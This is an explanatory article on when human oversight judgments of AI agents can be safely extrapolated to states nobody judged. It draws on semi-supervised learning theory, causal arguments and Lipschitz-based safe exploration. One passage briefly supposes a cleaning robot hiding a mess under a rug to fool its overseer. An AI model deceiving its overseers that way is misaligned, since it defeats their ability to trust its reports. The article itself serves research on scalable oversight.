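# When human oversight labels can be safely extrapolated to unvisited states

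## What does it mean to extrapolate a human judgment?

People oversee an AI system by watching what it does and approving, blocking, correcting or scoring its actions. Each judgment concerns one situation, but a system that drives a car or works through a long software task meets far more situations than any overseer can inspect. Its developers therefore extrapolate human judgments, which means they apply what a person decided in one situation to others that nobody judged. Some extrapolation is unavoidable, because the exact situation a person judged hardly ever recurs.

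The problem entered AI safety research when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed "bad extrapolations from limited samples" among the causes of accidents with learning systems. Much of the relevant theory is older and comes from semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. The practical cases come largely from robots and vehicles whose supervisors can step in.

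### A car whose supervisor can take the wheel

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) studies how to train a simulated self-driving car while a person supervises and can take over at any moment. Most of its terms are standard. A state describes whatever in the agent's situation the decision or judgment depends on, such as the car's speed and position, the lane markings and the lorry ahead. An action is what the agent does next, here a steering movement and some throttle or brake. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The takeover function I(s, a) equals 1 when the human rejects the action that the agent proposes in state s, and 0 when she allows it.

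A predicted state is a future state that a simulator or learned model computes from the present one. In the system that Cai and colleagues built, a short-range model predicts where the car would be after each step if it kept repeating its proposed action. The supervisor sees this path on a screen and intervenes if it leads into another vehicle or off the road. The learning algorithm then attaches her correction to the present state and the first several predicted states. But she chose that steering movement for the car's present position, and a different movement might be right a second later.

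An oversight label is a human judgment about a state or an action. The intended rule is the function that maps each state to the label the human would give it if someone asked her and she had full information. Nobody can observe the whole function, but each honest label gives its value for one state, sometimes with an error. An extrapolated label is a guess at the function's value for a state that nobody judged.

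### What each kind of label means

An approval means that the agent's action is acceptable in this state, though another action might have been better. A veto means that the action is unacceptable, but it doesn't specify what the agent should have done instead.

The content of a veto is narrower than it looks. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose to read every piece of feedback as a choice among options, some of which nobody spelled out. When a person switches a robot off, her options were to press the button or to do nothing. Pressing it therefore expresses a comparison between two trajectories: the one in which the robot halts and stays where it is, and the one it was about to follow. In their model the probability that a person picks an option grows exponentially with the value of the trajectory it leads to:

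P(off) = exp(β · r_stop) / [exp(β · r_stop) + exp(β · r_continue)]

Here r is the value of each trajectory to the human, and β measures how reliably she chooses the better one. If stopping is better by one unit, she presses the button 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. A veto is therefore close to a hard constraint if the overseer is careful, but weak evidence if she is distracted. Either way, it doesn't show that the state itself is bad. For example, a supervisor may block a lane change without objecting to the car being in that lane.

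A correction carries more information, because the human supplies a better action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a learner can treat the intervention itself as a sign that the preceding behaviour was poor, or it can learn from the corrected trajectory. The first use labels states before the takeover and the second labels states after it, but the boundary between them is blurred. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people correct a car late and then overreact. The raw label, taken literally, would therefore mark the wrong stretch of road. The paper's algorithm, which adjusts the speed of a driver-assistance system, extends each pedal intervention backwards by half its length, up to a limit of three seconds, and then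 averages the driver's speed with the system's own. In a simulator study with 43 participants, drivers intervened less often with the adjusted system and were more satisfied with it.

A preference ranks two behaviours but doesn't show whether either is acceptable. A supervisor may prefer the slower of two overtaking manoeuvres and still consider both reckless. Even a score may be relative. Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner relative to what they expected of it. A supervisor might therefore praise a manoeuvre in the first week of training and reprimand the same manoeuvre in the tenth, which makes it hard to apply old scores to an agent that has since improved.

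All five kinds usually concern behaviour that the human has watched. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this observed feedback from hypothetical feedback, which is about things that have not happened. One of its examples is telling a household robot to keep off the carpet whenever it is carrying a mop. This instruction covers unvisited states because the human has done the extrapolating herself. But she may not have foreseen that the only way out of a burning room could be across the carpet.

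### Judged, unjudged and unvisited states

How much guesswork a label involves depends on whether the agent has visited the state and whether a human has judged it. If both have happened, there is little to extrapolate, but the human may have judged incorrectly, or the recorded description may leave out whatever she was reacting to.

Many visited states carry no judgment at all: the supervisor was watching and did nothing. Metz and colleagues remark that a system can interpret this silence as agreement when people are free to comment and don't. How good an inference that is depends on the person's reasons for staying silent, which Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, put into a formula. Their human intervenes with probability

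Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c )

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of the action she would take herself, E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of what she expects the robot to do, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the difference into a probability. Suppose her own action is better by one unit. If intervening costs her nothing, she steps in 84% of the time. If the effort is worth two units, she steps in only 16% of the time, and the other 84% of these inferior states pass without comment. Stakes matter too: she is quicker to stop a robot arm that is rushing towards a glass jar than one rushing towards a plastic jar.

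In the formula, the human decides whether to intervene before she sees the robot's action, so by staying silent she endorses the action she expected, which may differ from the one the robot took. Korkmaz and Bıyık trained policies on both silence and interventions, and these policies matched or beat five other methods on four simulated tasks. The simulated humans in those tests intervened according to the same formula, which favours the method. Still, under this model, silence is a weaker label than approval, and it is weakest where intervening is a nuisance.

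Extrapolation is easiest to justify when an unvisited state closely resembles states that a human has judged, such as another bend of the same radius, at the same speed, in the same weather. Even then, there is evidence for caution. Schwager and colleagues report earlier road data in which individual drivers intervened consistently at a few curves but not at comparable ones. They concluded that the system should adjust its speed only where a driver had repeatedly intervened. These interventions concerned comfort, and people may well be more uniform about danger, but the drivers apparently saw differences between curves that the engineers described as alike.

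Other unvisited states are unlike anything a person has judged. For example, a car trained on dry motorways might encounter a flooded street. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap. They also warn that learned systems often remain confident when they make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, so the agent may not detect that the conditions are unfamiliar. A predicted state can be familiar or unfamiliar, depending on how far ahead the model predicts and how quickly the scene changes.

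Developers can reduce the number of unjudged states by collecting more labels. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, describes three ways to do this: an algorithm can query an expert about states the learner has reached, a robot can ask for help, or a human can take control. Each method trades off coverage (how well the judged states represent those the agent later visits) against safety and the expert's time, and all three still require extrapolation.

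### What "safely" means

Some extrapolated labels will be wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often it happens and on what follows, so a natural measure of risk is a product:

risk = (chance that the extrapolated label is wrong) × (cost of acting on it if it is)

Here, an extrapolation is safe when this product is small enough, for instance smaller than the cost of asking a human.

Suppose that 1% of a car's extrapolated approvals are wrong. If each mistake is a missed exit that wastes $5 of fuel and time, the expected loss is 5 cents per decision, and paying someone $1 to check each decision would cost far more than it saves. If each mistake is instead a fatal collision, crudely valued at $5 million, the same 1% gives an expected loss of $50,000 per decision. The error rate would have to fall to one in a hundred million to bring that loss down to 5 cents.

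Repeated decisions widen the gap. Over 100 decisions with independent errors at 1% each, the chance of at least one wrong label is about 63%. For missed exits, the total loss is small, and the supervisor can correct the label after each mistake, which improves later extrapolations. Correcting the label can't undo an irreversible mistake. Multiplying probability by loss also treats a frequent small loss and a rare enormous one as equal when the products are equal, and many people would refuse that trade. Amodei and colleagues mention alternatives for such cases, including optimising for the worst outcome or capping the probability of a very bad one.

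The harm from a wrong extrapolation also depends on the direction of the error. A wrongly extrapolated approval may send the car into traffic, while a wrongly extrapolated veto usually makes it wait, although stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a level crossing. Whether an action is reversible also depends on the state in which it is taken. Amodei and colleagues observe that a flying robot may dive towards the ground as long as it can still pull out in time, so a dive that is recoverable at one height may not be at a lower one.

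Irreversible actions are rare in some current deployments. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic found that most AI agent actions were low-risk and reversible, and that only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences, such as messages to outside recipients. This makes extrapolation safer on average. But harmless actions dominate an average error rate, so it is almost useless for estimating the error rate on the few actions where a mistake would matter most.

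### Semi-supervised learning and the 2016 proposal

Semi-supervised learning studies the same problem more abstractly. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) defines the standard setting as a collection of examples in which some have labels and the rest do not. For the car, the labelled examples are the moments a supervisor judged, and the unlabelled ones are the rest of the recorded driving. The unlabelled examples can help only if the distribution of examples carries information about their labels, for instance if nearby examples, or examples in the same cluster, tend to share a label. Otherwise, the unlabelled data don't improve the predictions and can make them worse.

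In transduction, the learner labels only a known, finite set of examples, as when it fills in the missing labels on last month's driving logs. In induction, it produces a rule for every possible example, including those that turn up later. A component that approves or vetoes actions on tomorrow's roads needs such a rule. Chapelle and colleagues cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a harder problem as a step towards an easier one, which favors transduction when only a fixed set matters. A fixed set also makes oversight more practical, because people can check a sample of the extrapolated labels before anyone relies on them.

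An agent rarely encounters a fixed set of states, because its actions determine which states come next and training changes its policy. Textbook methods typically assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging distribution. Amodei and colleagues note that this assumption may fail for agents.

Their 2016 paper nevertheless used semi-supervised learning as its model for scalable oversight, the problem of making a system respect an objective that is impractical to evaluate often. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an idea the paper credits to an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of its authors, the agent learns by trial and error but sees its reward on only a small fraction of its steps or episodes, though its designers judge it on all of them. The episodes with visible rewards may be chosen at random, or the agent may request the ones it would learn most from.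 The agent could ignore the other episodes, but then it would learn very slowly.

One way to do better is to find signals that are easier to obtain than the full human judgment and learn when they predict it reliably. A cleaning robot whose true reward is a detailed human inspection might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection well, and later that visible dirt predicts it almost as well with even less effort. Amodei and colleagues hoped that this would also discourage deception, since a robot that hides a mess under the rug makes the user's reaction a worse predictor of the real reward. As a first experiment, they suggested simple control tasks with a reward on a random 10% of episodes. A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots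 using human comparisons that covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment.

In the 2016 version of the problem, the human's judgment is correct but scarce. The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses the term for supervising models whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. In that setting, the labels may be wrong even in the states where people gave them. An extrapolation can then correctly reproduce an overseer's verdict in many new states and still miss what she would have decided with full information.

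## What must be assumed before any label can be extrapolated?

Even a supervisor who never makes a mistake labels only the states she judges. Suppose ten states remain unjudged and each is either safe or unsafe. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label them, all consistent with her judgments so far. Each state is safe in exactly half of these labelings, so if all the labelings are equally plausible, no learner can predict a state's label better than a coin toss. More judgments of other states don't help, because each one determines the label of only the state it concerns. Knowing which of the ten states the agent will meet most often doesn't help either.

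Extrapolation therefore needs an assumption that rules out some labelings or makes some more plausible than others. Learning theorists have studied how strong this assumption must be, mostly by asking how much unlabelled examples help. The question matters for oversight because unjudged states are easy to collect. A car can record millions of them while its supervisor judges a few hundred.

### When the rule could be anything

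Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, compare two learners that receive correct labels for randomly drawn states. The informed learner also knows exactly how often every state occurs, which is more than any finite set of recordings could tell it. The uninformed learner only has to reproduce the labels it has seen. Let m(ε, δ) be the number of labels a learner needs so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it mislabels at most a fraction ε of the states it will meet. If there are finitely many states and the true rule could be any function on them, then

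m_uninformed(2ε, 2δ) ≤ m_informed(ε, δ)

With the same number of labels, a learner that doesn't know the distribution of states has at most twice the error rate and twice the chance of failure of one that does. This limit holds however many unjudged states there are.

The proof pairs each possible rule with a second rule that gives the same label to every judged state and the opposite label to every unjudged one. The supervisor's labels are the same under both rules, so the informed learner must give the same answers under both. Suppose 20% of the states the agent encounters are unjudged. The learner's answer on each of these states is wrong under one of the two rules, so its error rates under the two rules add up to at least 20%, and one of them is at least 10%. The uninformed learner's error rate is at most 20%, which it reaches if it gets every unjudged state wrong.

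The only remedy in this setting is to judge nearly every state. If a car could meet a million equally frequent states, its supervisor would have to judge about 3.9 million random draws before only 2% of the states were left unjudged. Even if the agent chooses its questions, it can't reliably avoid catastrophe by asking only a few without further assumptions.

The result changes once the rule has a known structure. Suppose there are n possible features, and the supervisor vetoes exactly when one particular feature is present, but the learner doesn't know which. Of these features, one occurs in half of all states and each of the others in 1%. Golovnev and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed doesn't depend on n if the learner knows these frequencies, but grows with the logarithm of n if it doesn't. Knowing the frequencies helps because all the rules based on rare features almost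 always give the same answer, "no veto", so the learner can treat them as one rule.

This saving would be dangerous in oversight. If the feature that matters is a child on the road, the learner may choose a rule based on some other rare feature. That rule would be wrong in only about 2% of states but would miss 99% of the vetoes.

### How much the distribution of states can be worth

Real rules lie somewhere between these cases. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) conjectures that for any class of candidate rules, knowing the distribution of states reduces the number of labels needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor, which may depend on the class but not on the distribution. One version of the conjecture assumes that some rule in the class fits the labels perfectly, and the other (called agnostic) allows noisy labels and rules outside the class.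 The paper proves the first version for thresholds on a line and the second for thresholds and unions of intervals, in both cases for smooth distributions.

A threshold could be the highest speed at which a supervisor lets a car take a certain bend. Suppose a learner must mislabel at most 1% of the speeds that occur, with 95% confidence. If the distribution of speeds is unknown, the learner can use the highest approved speed as the limit, and 300 labels are enough. If the distribution is known, 185 labels are enough, because the learner can set the limit between the highest approved speed and the lowest vetoed one, with half of the probability in that range on each side. The ratio between the two label counts approaches two as the required confidence increases, and for small error rates no method can do appreciably better.

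However, the first method errs only by vetoing speeds that the supervisor would have accepted, whereas the second also approves some that she would have vetoed. An overseer might reasonably prefer the first method even though it needs 115 more labels.

Clusters in the speeds don't help unless something is known about where the threshold lies relative to them. The proof relies on stretching the line, which can make any smooth distribution uniform while a threshold remains a threshold.

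The conjecture is false in general. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, show that the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of states that its rules can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite and the supervised learner may make twice as many errors, a modified version of the first conjecture holds, with a factor that grows with the dimension and, slowly, with the accuracy required. If the dimension is infinite, the gap can be infinite. They construct a class that a learner can learn from a modest number of labels plus enough unlabelled examples, but without the unlabelled examples, no fixed number of labels is enough to do even slightly better than guessing.

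This construction sets no upper limit on how many unlabelled examples count as "enough", which weakens its case for recording unjudged states. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, point out that a supervised learner can always throw away most of its labels and imitate the semi-supervised one. So if the number of unlabelled examples is a fixed function of the number of labelled ones, any problem that the semi-supervised learner can solve is also solvable with labels alone. But this may take far more labels, which an overseer is short of.

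Less is known about the agnostic version. Mey and Loog's survey *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (2020) listed the corresponding bound for classes of finite dimension as an open problem. Göpfert and colleagues settle an important part of it by showing that if the labels in even a small region of the state space can vary freely, knowing the distribution doesn't make the error shrink at a faster rate.

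### No guarantee against making things worse

A developer might settle for a method that sometimes benefits from unjudged states and never does worse than ignoring them. Krijthe and Loog (2016) prove in *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning* that no such method exists for many common classifiers. They consider linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and approve a state if the total score is positive. In training, a loss function penalises scores on the wrong side of zero. The result covers losses that never rise as the score moves further towards the correct side, including those used in logistic regression and support vector machines.

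Any alternative to the classifier that fits the judged states best must do worse on those states. On the unjudged states, the true label could be a veto wherever the alternative gives a higher score than the best-fitting classifier, and an approval wherever it gives a lower one. The alternative would then do no better on any unjudged state, so its total loss would be higher. Nobody has judged those states, so nobody can rule out this labelling.

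The guarantee that Krijthe and Loog rule out is very strict. It covers every labelling, however implausible, and it concerns the training loss rather than the number of wrong labels. It can sometimes be achieved with the squared loss, because that loss penalises scores for being too high even on the correct side. Suppose an unjudged state has a score of 3, where the target is 1 for an approval and −1 for a veto. The loss is 4 if the supervisor would approve and 16 if she would veto. Lowering the score to 2 reduces these losses to 1 and 9, so the loss falls whichever label is right. But the classifier still approves the state, so the supervisor gains nothing. Krijthe and Loog acknowledge that such improvements may not carry over to classification, although related methods have performed well in experiments.

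### When the states and the rule are independent

A supervisor's rule is unlikely to be the worst possible one, so unjudged states might still help on average. Seeger (2000), in *Input-dependent Regularization of Conditional Density Models*, identifies a common modelling assumption under which they don't. In the standard model, one set of parameters, μ, determines which states occur, and another, θ, determines how a state is labelled. The learner starts with beliefs about both and treats them as independent. After it has seen n judged states x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and any number of unjudged ones, its beliefs about the labelling rule are

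P(θ | all data) ∝ P(θ) · P(y₁ | x₁, θ) · … · P(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

The unjudged states don't appear in the formula. The learner can use them to learn about μ, the distribution of states, but by assumption μ is independent of θ, the rule. Seeger's remedy is to drop this assumption and let the learner's initial beliefs about the rule depend on the distribution of states.

Even under independence, unjudged states can help a learner choose among the rules that fit its labels, as Göpfert and colleagues note. In the speed example, the learner used the distribution to set its limit where errors would be infrequent, even though the distribution held no information about where the supervisor's limit was.

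Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that whether independence is a reasonable assumption depends on the direction of cause and effect. In their view, the distribution of a cause usually carries no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. They call semi-supervised learning "pointless" when the state causes the label, because knowing which states are common then reveals nothing about how they are labelled. But the distribution of states can help when the label causes the state. For example, someone who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, so the intention (the label) causes the image. Images then tend to form groups, one for each digit, and a learner can find the groups before it sees any labels. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) makes the more general claim that when a learner predicts causes from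 effects, the distribution of its inputs should contain information about the answer.

This argument rests on a plausible assumption, and Schölkopf and colleagues say they prove no theorems. They tested its main prediction by sorting published results by causal direction. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven regression datasets where the predicted quantity was a cause of the inputs (p = 0.016), but brought no significant improvement in the nine where it was an effect (p = 0.65). They also looked at 26 classification datasets on which other researchers had tried self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own predictions. Self-training helped on several of the datasets where the label caused some of the features or shared a hidden cause with them, but not significantly on the three where the features caused the label. The number of datasets is small, and Schölkopf and colleagues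 describe their sorting of the classification datasets as subjective. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that later work on language processing found a similar pattern.

### Does a supervisor's judgment depend on what is common?

None of these papers discusses human oversight, so applying them to it is an inference. A supervisor looks at the road and then decides whether to intervene, so the state causes the label. The distribution of states alone therefore shouldn't help a learner predict her judgments. A learner could use another million kilometres of unjudged driving to estimate how often a car ends up close behind a lorry, but not to predict whether the supervisor would let it overtake there.

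The same causal direction has an advantage. If the supervisor's judgment depends only on the state, her rule should stay the same when the car moves to a city with different traffic. Schölkopf and colleagues draw this conclusion for causal prediction in general, but warn that the learned version of a rule may still need adjusting. With limited data, a learner tends to choose a simple function that fits the states common in the first city, and that function may be a poor fit for the states common in the second.

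There are good reasons to doubt, however, that states and judgments are independent. Road engineers try to prevent situations that people consider dangerous, and an agent trained on vetoes learns to avoid them. Dangerous states then become rare, which makes rarity a sign of danger. Göpfert and colleagues analyse an artificial problem of this form, with two states of which the rarer always has the negative label. A learner who knows this can label both states by counting how often each occurs, without any human judgments. The method works badly when the two states are almost equally common. For any fixed number of observations, the frequencies can be so close that the learner is nearly as likely to swap the labels as to get them right.

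Rarity is also an ambiguous sign in practice. A car may rarely meet a tram because its city has only one tram line, and it may tailgate constantly early in training because it hasn't yet learned not to.

A hidden hazard can also link the distribution to the verdict. Ice on the road makes tyres slip, leads other drivers to brake early, and prompts the supervisor to take the wheel. Schölkopf and colleagues include datasets with such a hidden common cause among those where unlabelled data may help. Recordings of slipping tyres and early braking might form a recognisable group, and a few vetoes could then show how to label it. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) develops a method for problems whose features include both causes and effects of the label, and it relies on the effects to make unlabelled data useful. Mey and Loog note that the two are often easy to tell apart in medicine, where the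 effects of an illness are its symptoms.

How much this helps an overseer depends on what the label records. If it records her reaction to what she can see, the visible state causes the label and the original argument applies. If it records a fact, such as whether the road is icy, that fact may cause the visible features. The intended rule assumes full information, so it is closer to the second case than a half-second veto is.

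### What a useful assumption has to do

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that only prior knowledge of how the labels relate to the structure of the unlabelled data justifies semi-supervised learning. Knowledge of the labels alone can help, but a learner doesn't need unlabelled examples to use it.

Suppose the ten unjudged states are approaches to the same bend, five at 30 to 35 km/h and five at 60 to 65 km/h. If the supervisor approves every speed up to some limit, only 11 of the 1,024 labelings remain. This assumption concerns her rule, and it is enough to extrapolate from a judgment. If she approves 62 km/h, for example, she would approve everything slower. If we also assume that her limit lies in the gap between the two groups, only one labeling remains, in which she approves the slow approaches and vetoes the fast ones. This second assumption makes the unjudged states informative because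 it links where they lie to how she judges them. An assumption about the states alone wouldn't do this. For example, Mey and Loog report that merely knowing the low-dimensional surface on which the data lie gives no advantage.

The link must also match where the labels actually change. Ben-David and colleagues describe a case where each label has its own bell-shaped group of examples, one wider than the other. The best boundary mislabels about 17% of the examples, while a boundary through the sparsest region between the groups mislabels about 21%. In a more extreme case, the boundary through the sparsest region has twice the error of the best one. When two equally wide groups overlap heavily, the best boundary can run through the densest region.

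Unjudged recordings can't reveal such a mistake, because they look the same wherever the supervisor's limit is. A developer has to test the link with fresh judgments, and the most useful ones are in states where a rival assumption would predict a different label.

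## How far does one label reach if safety changes gradually?

In the speed example, extrapolation worked because the supervisor's limit lay in the gap between two groups of approaches. Extrapolation also works without such groups if safety changes only gradually from one state to the next. Engineers who let robots explore unfamiliar ground have relied on this assumption for about a decade, because it turns one measurement into a guarantee about the surrounding area. Their safety scores usually come from sensors, but the same reasoning applies to scores that an overseer gives.

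### From one score to a safe radius

Let f(s) be the true safety score of state s. The function f is Lipschitz continuous if, for every pair of states s and s′,

|f(s) − f(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

Here d is a distance between states, which the developer has to choose, and the Lipschitz constant L is the largest change in score per unit of distance. If a measurement shows that the score at s is at least l, then the score at s′ can't be lower than l minus the largest possible drop between them:

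f(s′) ≥ f(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ l − L · d(s, s′)

If h is the lowest acceptable score, s′ is safe whenever l − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. The label therefore covers every state within a distance of (l − h) / L from s.

Suppose an overseer scores spots on a sloping lawn for a robot mower, from 1 for level ground to 0 for ground where the mower would tip over. A spot is safe if it scores at least 0.5, and the score changes by at most 0.1 per metre. A spot that scores 0.8 is 0.3 above the limit, so everything within 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 metres is safe, and one label covers about 28 square metres of lawn. If the overseer's scores can be off by 0.1, the true score may be only 0.7, and the reach falls to 2 metres.

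Repeating the calculation from an unscored spot doesn't extend this reach. Two metres from the scored spot, the score is at least 0.6, which allows one more metre and gives the same 3-metre limit. At that limit, the lower bound is 0.5, which leaves no margin, so someone has to score a spot there before the mower can go further. If the new score is 0.7, the certified area extends by another 2 metres.

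### A bare yes has no reach

An approval shows only that the score is at least h, so the lower bound l is h and the reach is (h − h) / L = 0. The spot might score 0.9, or it might score 0.5001 and have unsafe ground a few millimetres away. Vetoes don't certify anything either, since they only restrict how high nearby scores can be. A dense set of approvals does restrict how far the score can fall between approved spots. Halfway between two that are a metre apart, the score is at least 0.45, which may be tolerable if the limit already includes a safety factor.

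This is awkward for oversight because, as Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) point out in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, people more naturally answer yes or no. They illustrate the difference with states on a line. If the score is a linear function of the state, even noisy scores are enough to determine whether almost any state is safe, except those near the limit. Yes-or-no labels, even without errors, leave every state between the approved and the vetoed ones uncertain.

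Methods for binary labels therefore need a further assumption. Bennett and colleagues assume that the overseer's rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity, and their agent takes an action only if every rule in the class that fits her labels allows it. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) uses a generalised linear model, in which the yes-or-no answers depend on an underlying weighted sum of features. That sum can supply the missing margin if the model is right.

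The overseer could also keep her answers binary but raise her standard. If she says yes only to spots that score at least 0.65, each yes has a margin of 0.15 and a reach of 1.5 metres. But she would then turn down some safe spots, and she would have to apply the stricter standard consistently.

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, do not use a score. They assume that similar actions in similar states lead to similar states, so a robot's past moves narrow down where an untried action could take it. They count the action as safe if the robot can return to its starting area from every possible outcome. But an overseer may object to a mower crossing a flower bed even if the mower can return.

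### Exploring one measurement at a time

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, built the certificate into an algorithm called SafeMDP. Their robot knows where each move leads but not which places are safe. It starts in a small set of safe states, between which it can travel freely, and then repeats four steps:

1. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to all the measurements so far. This gives each state a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger where measurements are far away. The interval μ ± √β · σ contains the true score with high probability if β is large enough. The algorithm keeps only the overlap with earlier intervals, so its bounds never loosen.
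2. It applies the Lipschitz rule, using the lower end of each interval as l. A state passes if it lies within reach of some state in the current safe set.
3. Of the states that pass, it keeps those that the robot can enter from the safe set and from which it can return there through other states that passed.
4. It looks for safe states where a favourable measurement would certify something new. The robot travels to the one with the widest interval, along a safe path, and takes a measurement.

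The algorithm stops when no such states remain or when their intervals are narrow enough. The third step is necessary because a state can be safe and still be a trap, such as the floor of a crater with steep walls. The starting states have, in effect, only binary labels. They are known to be safe, but not by how much, so the algorithm sets their lower bound to h, and they certify no other state until measurements raise that bound. A Gaussian process treats neighbouring scores as correlated, so nearby measurements can raise the lower bound of a state that the robot has never visited.

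Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe state during the whole run. They also prove that after a finite number of measurements it has found the entire area that it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof requires a correct L, bounded measurement noise and a correct bound B on how rough the safety function is (technically, on its norm). It also requires very wide intervals:

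β = 2B + 300 · γ · log³(t/δ)

Here t is the number of measurements and γ is the most information that t measurements could provide about the function. If γ is only 1 and δ is 5%, the second term exceeds 44,000 by the tenth measurement.

In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2 and judged safety from the intervals alone, without the Lipschitz rule, so the theorem doesn't cover the test. A simulated rover explored a digital model of 120 by 70 metres of Mars, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that it could enter but not leave. The setting suits the problem because a real rover may travel 20 metres before operators on Earth can send new instructions. Within 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored the need to return quickly got stuck, and one that ignored the safety limit drove into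 the crater. The results are encouraging, but they come from a single stretch of terrain and settings the researchers had to tune, so they give little idea of how often the method would fail elsewhere.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, so it no longer has to assume the roughness bound B. Scores within a radius λ of a state can differ from that state's score by up to L · λ, so the method has to allow for an averaging error of that size, however many measurements it takes. On the lawn, averaging over a radius of 1 metre would reduce the margin by 0.1 and shorten the reach from 3 metres to 2. In a simulation on Martian terrain, the method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without entering an unsafe state, while an earlier method based on Gaussian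 processes took 10.73 seconds and entered one.

### Certificates that expire

If safety also changes over time, an old measurement certifies less than a fresh one. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, use one Lipschitz constant for distance, L_s, and another for time, L_t. A score of at least l at state s and time t then guarantees that

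f(s′, t′) ≥ l − L_s · d(s, s′) − L_t · |t′ − t|

Suppose rain softens the lawn and lowers its scores by up to 0.05 per hour. After two hours, the label of 0.8 reaches 2 metres instead of 3. After six hours, it no longer certifies even the spot the overseer scored.

Changing conditions also make it harder to guarantee a way back, because the state that the robot came from may no longer be safe when it returns. Wachi and colleagues therefore require an exit to a state that will still be safe at the next step. Their algorithm had no failures in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, while a version that ignored time failed in 36. Their algorithm was also very cautious, recognising only 43% of the safe states as safe. The simulation generated its changes with the same L_t that the algorithm received, an advantage that a real robot wouldn't have.

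An overseer's standards can drift too, so a certificate based on her old scores would need a limit on how fast those standards change, and that limit would be hard to obtain.

### Who supplies L?

If the lawn's true constant is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the score could fall to 0.2 at the edge of the 3-metre circle, and the mower would still treat the spot as safe. A constant that is too high is less dangerous. Bıyık and colleagues note that, for their method, the guarantee still holds but exploration becomes less efficient. Exploration may even stop. With L set to 0.3, the reach is 1 metre, and a mower that moves in steps of 1.5 metres can't leave its starting point.

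Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured what happens when a related smoothness assumption is wrong. They studied SafeOpt, the 2015 algorithm that SafeMDP extends, which tunes a machine while trying to avoid dangerous settings. These settings correspond to states. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on the same test function under each of three conditions. With the correct roughness bound, no run tried an unsafe setting. With a bound that was a quarter of the true value, 1,338 runs did. With intervals of two standard deviations, a common shortcut, 2,862 did. They calculated a valid L from the test function itself, so the failures came from intervals that were too narrow.

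Fiedler and colleagues conclude that engineers currently have no way to derive the roughness bound from what they know about a machine. They propose a simpler rule that certifies a state if

y − E − L · d ≥ h

where y is a measured score and E is the largest possible measurement error. This is the calculation that reduced the mower's reach to 2 metres. If L and E are correct, every certified state is safe with certainty. The Gaussian process only helps to decide where to measure next, so a poor model can slow exploration but can't make it unsafe.

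L must still be determined. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) treats a known L as a reasonable assumption, on the grounds that many methods can estimate it from data. Fiedler and colleagues had already objected that such estimates require measurements, which must themselves be safe. For example, *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* (2026), which concerns repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, follows earlier work that estimates L from an evenly spaced grid of samples. A robot would have to enter unsafe states to collect such a grid. Estimates from samples also tend to be too low, which is dangerous because it overstates how far a label reaches. Without noise, the steepest slope between two samples can never exceed the true L, and it may be far lower if there is a ditch between them.

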